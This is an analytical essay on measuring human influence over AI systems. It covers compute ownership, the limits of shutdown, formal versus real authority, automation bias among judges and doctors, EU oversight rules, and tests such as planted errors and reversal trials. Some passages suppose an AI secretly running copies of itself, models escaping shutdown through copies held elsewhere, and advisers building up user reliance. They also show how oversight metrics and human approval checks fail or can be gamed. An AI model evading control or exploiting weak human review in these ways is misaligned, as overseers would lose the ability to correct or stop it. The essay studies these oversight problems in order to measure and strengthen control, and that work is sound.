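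At Colossus 1, the customer is also the developer, but the two can be different companies. For example, a bank could rent American chips to run Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is *open-weight*, meaning that anybody can download it. Moonshot would have shaped the model's answers without owning any of the chips, but it could not switch the model off. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips also helps Chinese models spread. The compute that the bank rents would be included in the United States' share if counted by chip owner, but in China's if counted by developer.

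Cloud companies also use compute to run AI developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move this compute to research. A developer's total compute can change by about 10–25% depending on how researchers treat these arrangements.

More than one state can have some control over the same chips. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Singapore can regulate Megaspeed, the United States can restrict which chips the company buys, and China can regulate its customers. Investigators have looked into whether some of Megaspeed's chips reached China, and the company denies that they did.

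### A sevenfold gap and a seven-month lag

Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of its computing capacity. The range is 3% to 12% if we apply the interval for Horinger and treat the figure for Colossus 2 as exact. The national gap is smaller. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, and its leading labs are six to nine months ahead, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

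Epoch AI finds a similar lag. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Comparisons made just after a Chinese release tend to show the gap at its narrowest. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat every American model except the two newest, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, and some observers think the lag has almost gone. American labs have released stronger models since then.

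A seven-month lag between labs with a sevenfold difference in compute is compatible with compute mattering a great deal, because compute has been growing extremely fast. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a lab with a seventh of a rival's compute has as much as the rival had about 17 months earlier. If both labs also have better methods that triple what each chip can achieve every year, their useful compute grows twelvefold a year, and the sevenfold gap amounts to a lag of about nine months.

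This calculation treats each country as one lab. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and that both countries divide their compute among many companies and uses. In its scenario, China holds 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that into one national project. A country that did this could catch up with a rival that had more compute but left it divided among companies.

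Another explanation for the short lag is that Chinese labs may use more efficient methods. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that limited access to compute constrains these labs, and some have responded with model designs that need less of it. If efficiency is the main reason for the short lag, compute share is a poor guide to capability, at least until American labs adopt the same designs.

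The labs may also rely on *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. TIME suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese models are competitive. If so, American compute would contribute to both American and Chinese models, and Chinese labs would find it easier to follow American labs than to overtake them.

Finally, Chinese labs may have more compute than the national figures show, because they rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Compute could then still be a good indicator, with some of it credited to the wrong country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and that Washington has begun to tighten its policies. If the new rules make foreign chips much harder to get and the lag grows, those chips were probably important, but if the lag stays the same, efficient methods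 or distillation are better explanations.

Compute share predicts revenue much better than it predicts test scores. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That is close to the ratio for compute, where China has one-seventh of the American total. Serving paying customers takes many chips, whereas a lab can match a rival's test scores with far fewer users. But companies also use revenue to buy chips, so the match doesn't show that more compute caused the higher sales.

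### The human share

People, companies and governments legally own essentially all compute, so the human share is close to 100%. Like the human share of capital, it would not fall if people lost influence to AI systems that made the decisions. It would not fall even if an AI system secretly ran copies of itself in somebody's data center, because the chips would still belong to their legal owner.

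The fraction of compute that AI agents allocate without human approval would be more informative than the fraction that humans own. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve users. If agents came to allocate half of the research and training compute without approval, and people's requests still determined how the rest was used, agents would control the use of about 25% of the total even though humans still owned all of it.

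Ordinary software already decides which chip runs which job without reducing the influence of the people who chose the jobs, so the measure should count only decisions about what work to do. It should also record how much work each approval covers. A data center with 100,000 chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If a manager approves that total once each morning and agents decide how to use it, a simple count would classify all of it as approved by a human.

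Epoch AI's public estimates cover who sells, owns and uses chips and where the chips end up, but they don't separate work started by people from work started by agents. Outsiders could not easily estimate the split from satellite images or customs data. The companies that run the jobs could estimate it more easily, because their records could show whether a person or an agent submitted each job.

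### Cutting the power

The main argument for counting compute anyway is that physical control may matter most in a crisis. An AI system can't run without chips and electricity, so people who can cut the power can still stop it as a last resort, even after they have delegated everything else. In a crisis, the chips' ownership and location therefore matter more than who assigned the most recent computing job. At a single site such as Colossus 1, the owner could shut down the machines, and so could a government able to enforce a shutdown order.

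Shutting down one site does little to stop a model if copies are running elsewhere. If the United States turned off all the AI compute within its borders, roughly 28% of the world's AI compute would still be running. If one copy of a model needs eight H100s, a site the size of Horinger could run about 10,000 copies. Stopping an open-weight model would require action by everyone who had downloaded it. Even at one site, cutting the grid connection may not stop the model, because large data centers usually have backup generators.

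The switch is also a crude form of control. Operators who can't see what an AI system is doing can stop it but don't know when they should, like the man with the button outside Hernes's closed box. A government may hesitate to shut a system down even when it has good reason to be suspicious, because a rival that keeps its own systems running would gain an advantage.

Using the switch also becomes more expensive as people come to depend on AI. Suppose a dangerous system would cause $500 billion of damage, and shutting it down in time would prevent all of it. If a shutdown costs $1 billion in lost services, it is worth doing whenever the chance of danger is above 0.2%. Once hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the system, a shutdown might cost $50 billion, and the operators would have reason to wait until the chance was above 10%, even though they would own the same chips and have the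 same switch.

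## If humans keep the legal authority to decide, do they still decide?

The owner of a data center can have the right to shut it down and still not know when to do so. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Its examples include shareholders with little control over their company's board, and executives who approve whatever their divisions propose. The distinction resembles the one between de jure and de facto power, except that here the de facto power comes from knowing more than the person with formal authority.

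### Who knows enough to choose?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal chooses among several projects and an agent recommends one. Suppose the principal is an official and the agent is an AI system. The official has probability E of learning enough to judge the projects, and the AI system has probability e. If the official is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the AI system recommends. If only the AI system is informed, she approves its recommendation, because some projects are harmful and she might do worse by guessing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

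The AI system therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Whether this is bad for the official depends on α, the chance that the AI system's favorite project is also hers. She gets her preferred result with probability E + (1 − E)eα.

| | E = 0.6, e = 0.6 | E = 0.05, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Official has the legal right to decide | 100% | 100% |
| Official really decides | 60% | 5% |
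| AI system really decides | 24% | 90% |
| Nothing happens | 16% | 5% |
| Official gets her preferred result if α = 0.5 | 72% | 50% |
| Official gets her preferred result if α = 1 | 84% | 95% |

Losing control and getting bad outcomes are separate problems. In the right-hand column, the official has lost nearly all her control, but she gets better results than in the left-hand column if α is above about 0.83.

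E can fall this far without any change in the law. Suppose the official needs 20 minutes to understand a case and works eight hours a day, so she can understand 24 cases a day. If she has to sign 40 decisions a day, she can understand 60% of them. If an AI system lets her office process 480 a day, she can understand 5%. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors also approve more proposals unchecked when a decision is urgent.

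She may also choose to check less, because the more capable and trustworthy the AI system is, the less she gains from checking it. In the model, being informed is worth (1 − αe) times the value of her preferred project. If that project is worth $100 to her, being informed is worth $70 when α is 0.5 and e is 0.6, but only $14.50 when α is 0.9 and e is 0.95. Checking less is sensible as long as α is 0.9, but an official who has stopped checking may not notice if it falls.

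Aghion and Tirole argue that employees look harder for good projects when their boss rarely overrules them. An AI system may not need this encouragement, in which case an official who rarely overrules it gives up control without getting extra effort in return.

### Judges who overrule algorithms

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. In the model, the official overrules a fraction E(1 − α) of the recommendations she receives. She overrules 3% if she understands 60% of cases and would object to 5% of recommendations, but also if she understands 5% of cases and would object to 60% of recommendations. The same override rate can therefore come from a careful official with a good AI system or an overwhelmed official with a terrible one. Subordinates may also avoid proposing what they expect their boss to reject, which makes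 the boss look less powerful than she is. Korpi made a similar point about strong unions that rarely strike.

American bail courts have produced some of the best evidence on overrides. In many of them, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial, and a judge then decides whether to release the defendant. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarizes research on one large city, where judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

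These judges had real authority, but most used it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the people each judge released with those the algorithm would have released if it had let out the same number, so that leniency would not count as error. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by relying on the almost random assignment of similar defendants to stricter and more lenient judges. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

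But 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which somebody had committed a serious violent offense while awaiting trial.

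*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers calculated a recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
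| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations in three-quarters of the cases in the right-hand column, but most would have matched anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by just 5.6 percentage points, so the column alone would overstate the algorithm's influence. Seeing it also didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the algorithm automatically would have made them worse, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

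The two studies disagree about whether the algorithm or the judge is better, but differences in the tools and judges could easily explain the disagreement. Both found that judges don't simply defer to the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reaches the same conclusion and mentions evidence that the effect of recommendations faded over time. It also describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, in which Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from an algorithm's advice.

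These findings may not apply to more capable systems. The Dane County tool used only age and criminal history, so the judge always had information that the tool lacked. A judge would have less to add to the output of a system that used the whole file, and less reason to object to it.

An algorithm's recommendations can also influence judges by protecting them from blame. Albright, an economist, found that lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has an excuse if that person commits a crime, so even a judge who knows the case well may follow it.

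### Doctors who follow bad advice

Radiologists have shown *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this effect from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but not enough to be a reliable safeguard.

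Repeating an AI's mistakes is weaker evidence of automation bias if we don't know what the person would have decided without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. Another 477 diagnoses were wrong without the AI and right with it.

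The pathologists caught 26 of the AI's errors, but the trial's figures imply that their final diagnosis was wrong about 366 times when the AI was right. The AI alone would have been right in 97.7% of readings, compared with 91.3% for pathologists using it. The pathologists kept real authority over the diagnosis, and patients would have received more accurate diagnoses if the pathologists had used that authority less.

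Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), similarly found people reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first impression, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe, which partly supports Aghion and Tirole's prediction about urgency.

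Doctors deferred more in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), which reports rates of 23.9% for trust in incorrect outputs and 4.6% for distrust of correct ones. But "trust" there meant ranking an output first, and doctors may be more careful with a real patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those who didn't. The notes should have differed if the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments.

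Human review is least useful in cases that people find hard themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 247 physicians that used complex cases because the AI model performed poorly on them. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time, so a hospital that counted on them to catch the model's mistakes would be relying on them in cases they also struggle with.

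Adding a doctor to an AI system also doesn't reliably improve on the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a newer trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI still weren't automatically better than the AI alone.

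If this pattern spreads, the case for a human veto will depend less on accuracy. People who want to keep doctors or judges in charge may have to accept somewhat worse decisions now so that humans can still step in if the AI system's goals turn out to differ from theirs.

### A legal right to say no

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the main European rule on human oversight, part of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions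 for police and border authorities.

The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

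Article 14 guarantees formal authority, since the overseer can always say no. Its requirements about understanding the system should also raise E. But it requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks and circumstances without setting a minimum time per case. The official with 480 cases a day could have a clear display, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and still understand only 5% of what she signs.

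A second reviewer with the same workload would help little. If each reviewer understands a random 5% of cases, the chance that at least one understands a given case is 9.75%. In practice the chance could be lower, because each may leave the checking to the other. Aghion and Tirole find this kind of free riding among several principals who share the benefit of a good decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including training with cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and no career penalty for overriding it. A manager who judges staff by how many cases they close can easily create such a penalty by accident, because someone who spends 20 minutes on an override will look slower than a colleague who approves everything.

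Critics worry that a duty of oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks over it. The developer of a faulty system can then blame the reviewer for missing its mistakes, and the reviewer can blame the system, much as Albright's judges could. A person harmed by the decision may find it harder to hold anyone responsible than if the agency had openly automated it.

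This is a good argument against treating a signature as proof of control, but a weaker one for abolishing the duty. The best bail judges and the pathologists who caught the AI's errors needed the right to disagree. A legal right to override seems necessary for human control in such settings, but far from sufficient.

### Companies that AI systems run

Another approach is to give legal status to organizations run by AI systems. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would manage. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The main aim is to make AI systems accountable, because when one of thousands of cooperating copies of an AI system causes harm, a court needs to know which human is behind it and whose assets to take. Every action by an A-corp would carry a secure digital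 certificate that investigators could trace to a human owner.

Wyoming and Tennessee law already recognizes organizations that make decisions through software. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, so a company there can't formally give an AI system a seat on its board. But its human directors could still approve everything an AI system proposes.

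The A-corp would separate formal from real authority by design. Its owner could withdraw all the money and close it down, but an owner who doesn't understand the business has little reason to interfere while it makes a profit. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might even give their AI managers a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for the AI systems' own goals, though the company would still count as entirely human-owned.

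Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that without A-corps, a few AI companies will probably get most of the profits from automation. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps with less economic damage than from taxing people, since AI systems may not value leisure. Humans would also keep the vote, and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or to limit the size of A-corps that hadn't earned trust.

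The reply is fairly convincing about inequality, because a registered company is easier to tax than anonymous software. But on disempowerment, it assumes voters will still control the government when AI systems run much of the economy, which is part of what the objection disputes.

The American states of Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Such laws may stop an AI system from owning property in its own name, but they don't stop human owners and officials from approving whatever AI systems recommend.

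### Elections in a state that AI runs

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole governments. They think politicians could come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. AI systems would also carry out much of the law. Citizens would still vote and ministers would still sign bills, but they might not be able to follow the reasoning behind the bills. An oversight board could investigate, but it might need other AI systems to explain what it found.

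Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even dictators are restrained because the people who work for them can refuse orders. Soldiers, for example, might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbors. AI soldiers and police would remove this restraint, and AI surveillance might let a government predict protests and stop them before they grew.

Elections could still give citizens influence in such a state, because voters can dislike the results without understanding each decision. In a related arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*, the agent acts without permission and the principal steps in afterwards only if the decision does the principal more harm than reversing it would. Their example is a president whom a legislature can remove by impeachment. If voters could replace a government whenever hospitals got worse, politicians would have reason to make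 the AI systems improve hospitals, even if nobody outside the health ministry knew how the systems worked.

Whether humans still decide depends on how expensive it is to change course. Reversing a policy, like shutting down an AI system, costs more once many services rely on it. If a better policy would save the public $40 billion a year but switching to it would cost $400 billion in disruption, a government with a four-year term has little reason to switch, and an election is unlikely to change the policy whichever party wins.

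Voters also need accurate information about results, and a losing government has to leave. Today, human journalists, election workers and judges help ensure both, and a president who refuses to go needs human soldiers and police to protect him. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is hard to test while people still do these jobs. Village elections in Maharashtra give some reason to take it seriously, because landowners there kept wages low even though officials counted the votes fairly. But those landowners benefited from cheap labor, whereas an AI-run state might serve its voters well as long as its AI systems' goals matched theirs.

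## What would a better indicator of human influence measure?

A better indicator of human influence would fall if AI systems came to make the decisions, even if people still owned every share and chip and held every public office. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and government. The table sorts these metrics by what they measure.

| Proposed metric | What it measures | Data today |
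|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of GDP | Resource share | Official statistics |
| AI's share of GDP | Resource share | No official figure, because national accounts divide income between labor and capital |
| Fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Count of decisions | No general count |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Resources used without approval | Partial, from AI companies' usage records |
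| Human-made share of popular content | Share of output | Partial, for example from music charts |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether people could understand the law | Legal texts are public, but there is no standard measure |
| How well voting and other democratic mechanisms work | Effects on outcomes | Studies of particular reforms |

Only the last metric tests whether people change what happens, and it requires a separate study for each mechanism.

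Even the simpler metrics are hard to define. Suppose a lawyer used to finish two contracts a week and now finishes ten with AI. AI's share of her output could be counted as 80%, because it accounts for the eight extra contracts, or as zero, because she checked and signed all ten.

Counting decisions raises a similar problem. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a hiring manager who weighs one candidate's score, profile and responses but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. The manager clicked both times, but a useful count of human decisions would include only the first.

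Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to providing data on unsupervised AI. It examined nearly a million actions by AI agents, of which about 73% appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These percentages are shares of actions rather than dollars. They cover one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

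*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes counting *decisive coalitions*, the groups that can settle a decision. A coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members. A board of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three people. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of the ten would be all human, but every coalition would still need at least one person. If they took a third seat, they could decide without any human vote. Counting coalitions therefore shows that the third seat matters most, while the human share of seats falls by the same 20 percentage points with each seat lost.

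A count of votes would still not detect an AI system's influence when a board chooses freely between two options that the system picked. Moon and Boudreaux call this *AI agenda control* and include it in their model, but measuring it would require a record of the options the board never saw.

### What existing trackers record

Anthropic's Economic Index, one of the most detailed trackers, covers how people use the company's AI model, Claude, across US states and hundreds of occupations. It separates *augmentation*, in which people collaborate with Claude, from *automation*, in which they delegate to it. Anthropic's *Economic Index primitives* adds five measures: task complexity, skill level, purpose, AI autonomy and success. Augmentation rose slightly in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The June edition added a survey of users.

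Other trackers are simpler. The website *Tracking AI Influence* combines indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society with a news feed. CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) introduces state-by-state estimates of US wages lost to job cuts that companies attribute to AI. These estimates measure resources, and they rely on companies giving the real reason for the cuts.

Some of Kulveit's co-authors also collect warning signs. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The second roundup reports that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists entered the Billboard charts in two months. Such a list can include events that no dashboard was designed to count, but it can't show a trend, because the events are chosen for being striking.

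*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an index that nobody has built yet. It would combine actors' resources with the means they use, the matters they can affect and how likely they are to succeed. Like Baldwin, the paper warns against reducing power to resources. But the index would compare groups such as technology companies and civil society, so it wouldn't directly measure influence that all of them lost to AI systems.

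### The same adoption, different amounts of control

Most of these trackers measure how much people use AI. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such measures don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all of a company's code, the engineers may be getting the software they want, or they may be accepting whatever the AI produces.

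The post suggests adding interviews. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Those people described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing work around AI. Interviewers in similar studies could also ask who can change an AI system's plan. An independent interviewer might get franker answers than the company that sells the product.

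People can also report how much control they feel they have, but the feeling may be wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people checking an AI agent's work and found that it made them more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

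Another remedy is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. The blog post gives the example of an artist who can carry out a particular vision, rather than one who picks from whatever an AI system generates. A prediction test needs a baseline. If a loan system approves 88% of applications, an employee who correctly predicts 90% of its decisions does only slightly better than someone who always guesses "approved." Being able to predict a system also doesn't mean controlling it, since a sailor can predict the tide without affecting it.

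A *planted-error test* comes closer to measuring control. The tester inserts a mistake that a reviewer should catch and records whether the reviewer catches it. ICO's *Human review* suggests a version in which organizations deliberately give reviewers misleading information.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones they had to approve. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

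The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97% of such prompts, which suggests that many of them aren't reading carefully either. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they seem to have much more influence over what it sets out to do than over each step. A test that plants errors only in commands wouldn't measure their influence over plans.

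Reviewers may also have too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. A commenter on the blog post adds that planted errors tend to be the kinds people already expect, and that oversight can fail even after someone spots a mistake, because that person fears liability or the organization responds slowly.

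### Power as a range of goals

A more formal approach is to measure how many different goals someone could achieve from their current position. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power roughly as the best result an agent could get, averaged over many possible goals. They compare three states, which we can illustrate with three positions of a town council that hires a bus company every year. Each company's value to the council depends on the council's goals and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

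| Council's position | Power |
|---|---|
| Must keep its present company forever | 1/2 |
| Can hire a second company, but only every other year | 7/12 |
| Can switch to the second company for good | 2/3 |

The first figure is the average of one random draw, and the last is the average of the better of two. In the middle case, a council that prefers the second company gets the average of the two companies' values. (The 7/12 assumes that the council cares about distant years as much as about next year.)

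The calculation assumes that the council can tell which company is better. If it can't and tosses a coin instead, it averages 1/2, the same as if it had no choice. With 99 companies to choose from, its power by this definition would be 0.99, but a random pick would still average 1/2. The blog post compares this to being handed a remote control for the universe without being told what the buttons do. A measure of human influence therefore has to count only the options people understand well enough to use.

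Some options also depend on someone else's cooperation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that an outcome can remain possible after a person loses the ability to bring it about themselves. If only the town's AI purchasing system could hire the second company, the council would have lost that option in practice.

Oberman (2026) objects in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that Turner's measure depends on which goals the researcher averages over, and that it counts luck as control. If the council's only company were always worth between 0.8 and 1, the council would score 0.9 despite having no choice.

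Oberman instead starts from one person's actual goals and asks what she could still guarantee whatever an AI adviser told her. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and she follows the adviser without thinking 20% of the time but otherwise chooses correctly. The worst possible adviser would mislead her on those occasions, so she can guarantee an average of 0.8. If she comes to follow it 70% of the time, she can guarantee only 0.3, although she is as free to ignore it as before. Planting bad advice and counting how often she takes it would give a rough estimate of this rate.

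This measures how exposed she is to a bad adviser, so the result is the same even if her actual adviser is excellent. The measurement also needs repeating, because reliance can grow with use. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval has no reason to build up reliance over 15 rounds of advice, but has one over 16.

### Testing the indicators

When people want one thing and an AI system recommends another, a valid indicator should predict which one the final decision follows. Researchers could record the preference and the recommendation before each decision, fit the indicator to half of the decisions and test it on the rest, much as Carroll and Kenkel tested their measure on disputes not used to fit it. Human ownership would fail this test among companies owned entirely by people, because it would be 100% whichever way a decision went. The test would still miss objections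 that people no longer bother to raise.

An indicator should also change when people suddenly gain or lose control. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic stopped asking many Claude Code users to approve each action by default, but at first left the setting unchanged for large business customers. Researchers with access to the data could compare the two groups before and after the change. The fraction of commands that a person approved would presumably fall sharply in the first group. But if those users had been approving 97% of prompts, their influence over the commands may have changed much less, and a good indicator would show only a small drop.

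A *reversal trial* tests control directly. Researchers pick some of an AI system's decisions at random, ask the people with formal authority to undo them, and record the success rate, time and cost. Unlike a count of overrides, this can detect power that people have but rarely use. The trial needs a comparison group of decisions made by people, because those can be hard to reverse too. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping people who still know how to do the work.

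### One company, several conclusions

Suppose an AI system sets prices, settles large claims and chooses suppliers at an insurance company. The table shows its results for two years.

| Measure | Last year | This year | How to raise the score without giving people more influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares owned by humans | 100% | 100% | Register shares to people who do whatever the AI system advises |
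| Board seats held by humans | 100% | 100% | Appoint directors who approve everything |
| Major decisions with a human signature | 90% | 100% | Require a click on every decision |
| Managers who feel in control | 70% | 85% | Give them a more reassuring display |
| Planted errors caught | 20 of 50 (40%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | Plant obvious errors |
| AI decisions reversed in trials | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | Choose decisions that are easy to undo |
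| Typical time to reverse one | 3 days | 19 days | Keep a special team ready for trials |
| Average cost of reversing one | $8,000 | $45,000 | Leave staff time out of the cost |

Ownership and board seats show no change in people's influence, while signatures and the survey show a gain. The planted errors and reversal trials show that people have lost a great deal of influence, and the drops are too large to be likely by chance.

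Averaging the measures would hide their disagreement. The mean of the percentages for shares, seats, signatures, errors and reversals falls from 78% to 68%. Without shares and seats, it falls from 63% to 46%. The equal weights are arbitrary, as they are in CINC.

The reversal trials are the best evidence here, provided that the company also ran them on similar decisions made by people. If managers reversed 26 of 40 of those (65%) in both years, the gap in reversal rates between human and AI decisions grew from 5 percentage points to 40. Knowing why 30 reversals of AI decisions failed this year would also help. If customers had already signed contracts, reversing a human decision could have failed too. If nobody could find out how to change the AI system's instructions, or it made the same decision again the next day, the managers have lost control to the system.

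The trials measure only whether the managers could change course if they needed to, so customers and shareholders may still be better off than before.

### When a measure becomes a target

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to have strong incentives to delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law." A limit based on any of their metrics would give companies or governments a reason to manipulate that metric. A company could report AI income as ordinary profit, or split one major decision into twenty minor ones. It could report no unsupervised spending by having a manager approve the whole year's budget in January. A legislature could make its laws shorter by leaving the details to regulations that an AI system writes.

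Tests of effects are harder to fake, but they can still be gamed. The insurance company could raise its catch rate by having a second AI system screen everything first, as Anthropic's automated check does. That might make the company much safer, but it wouldn't show that its managers had more control. An outside auditor could prevent some of this by testing people without the screening system, choosing the decisions at random and changing the type of planted error each time. The auditor would need access to the company's systems, and a company that expected a low score would have little reason to volunteer it.
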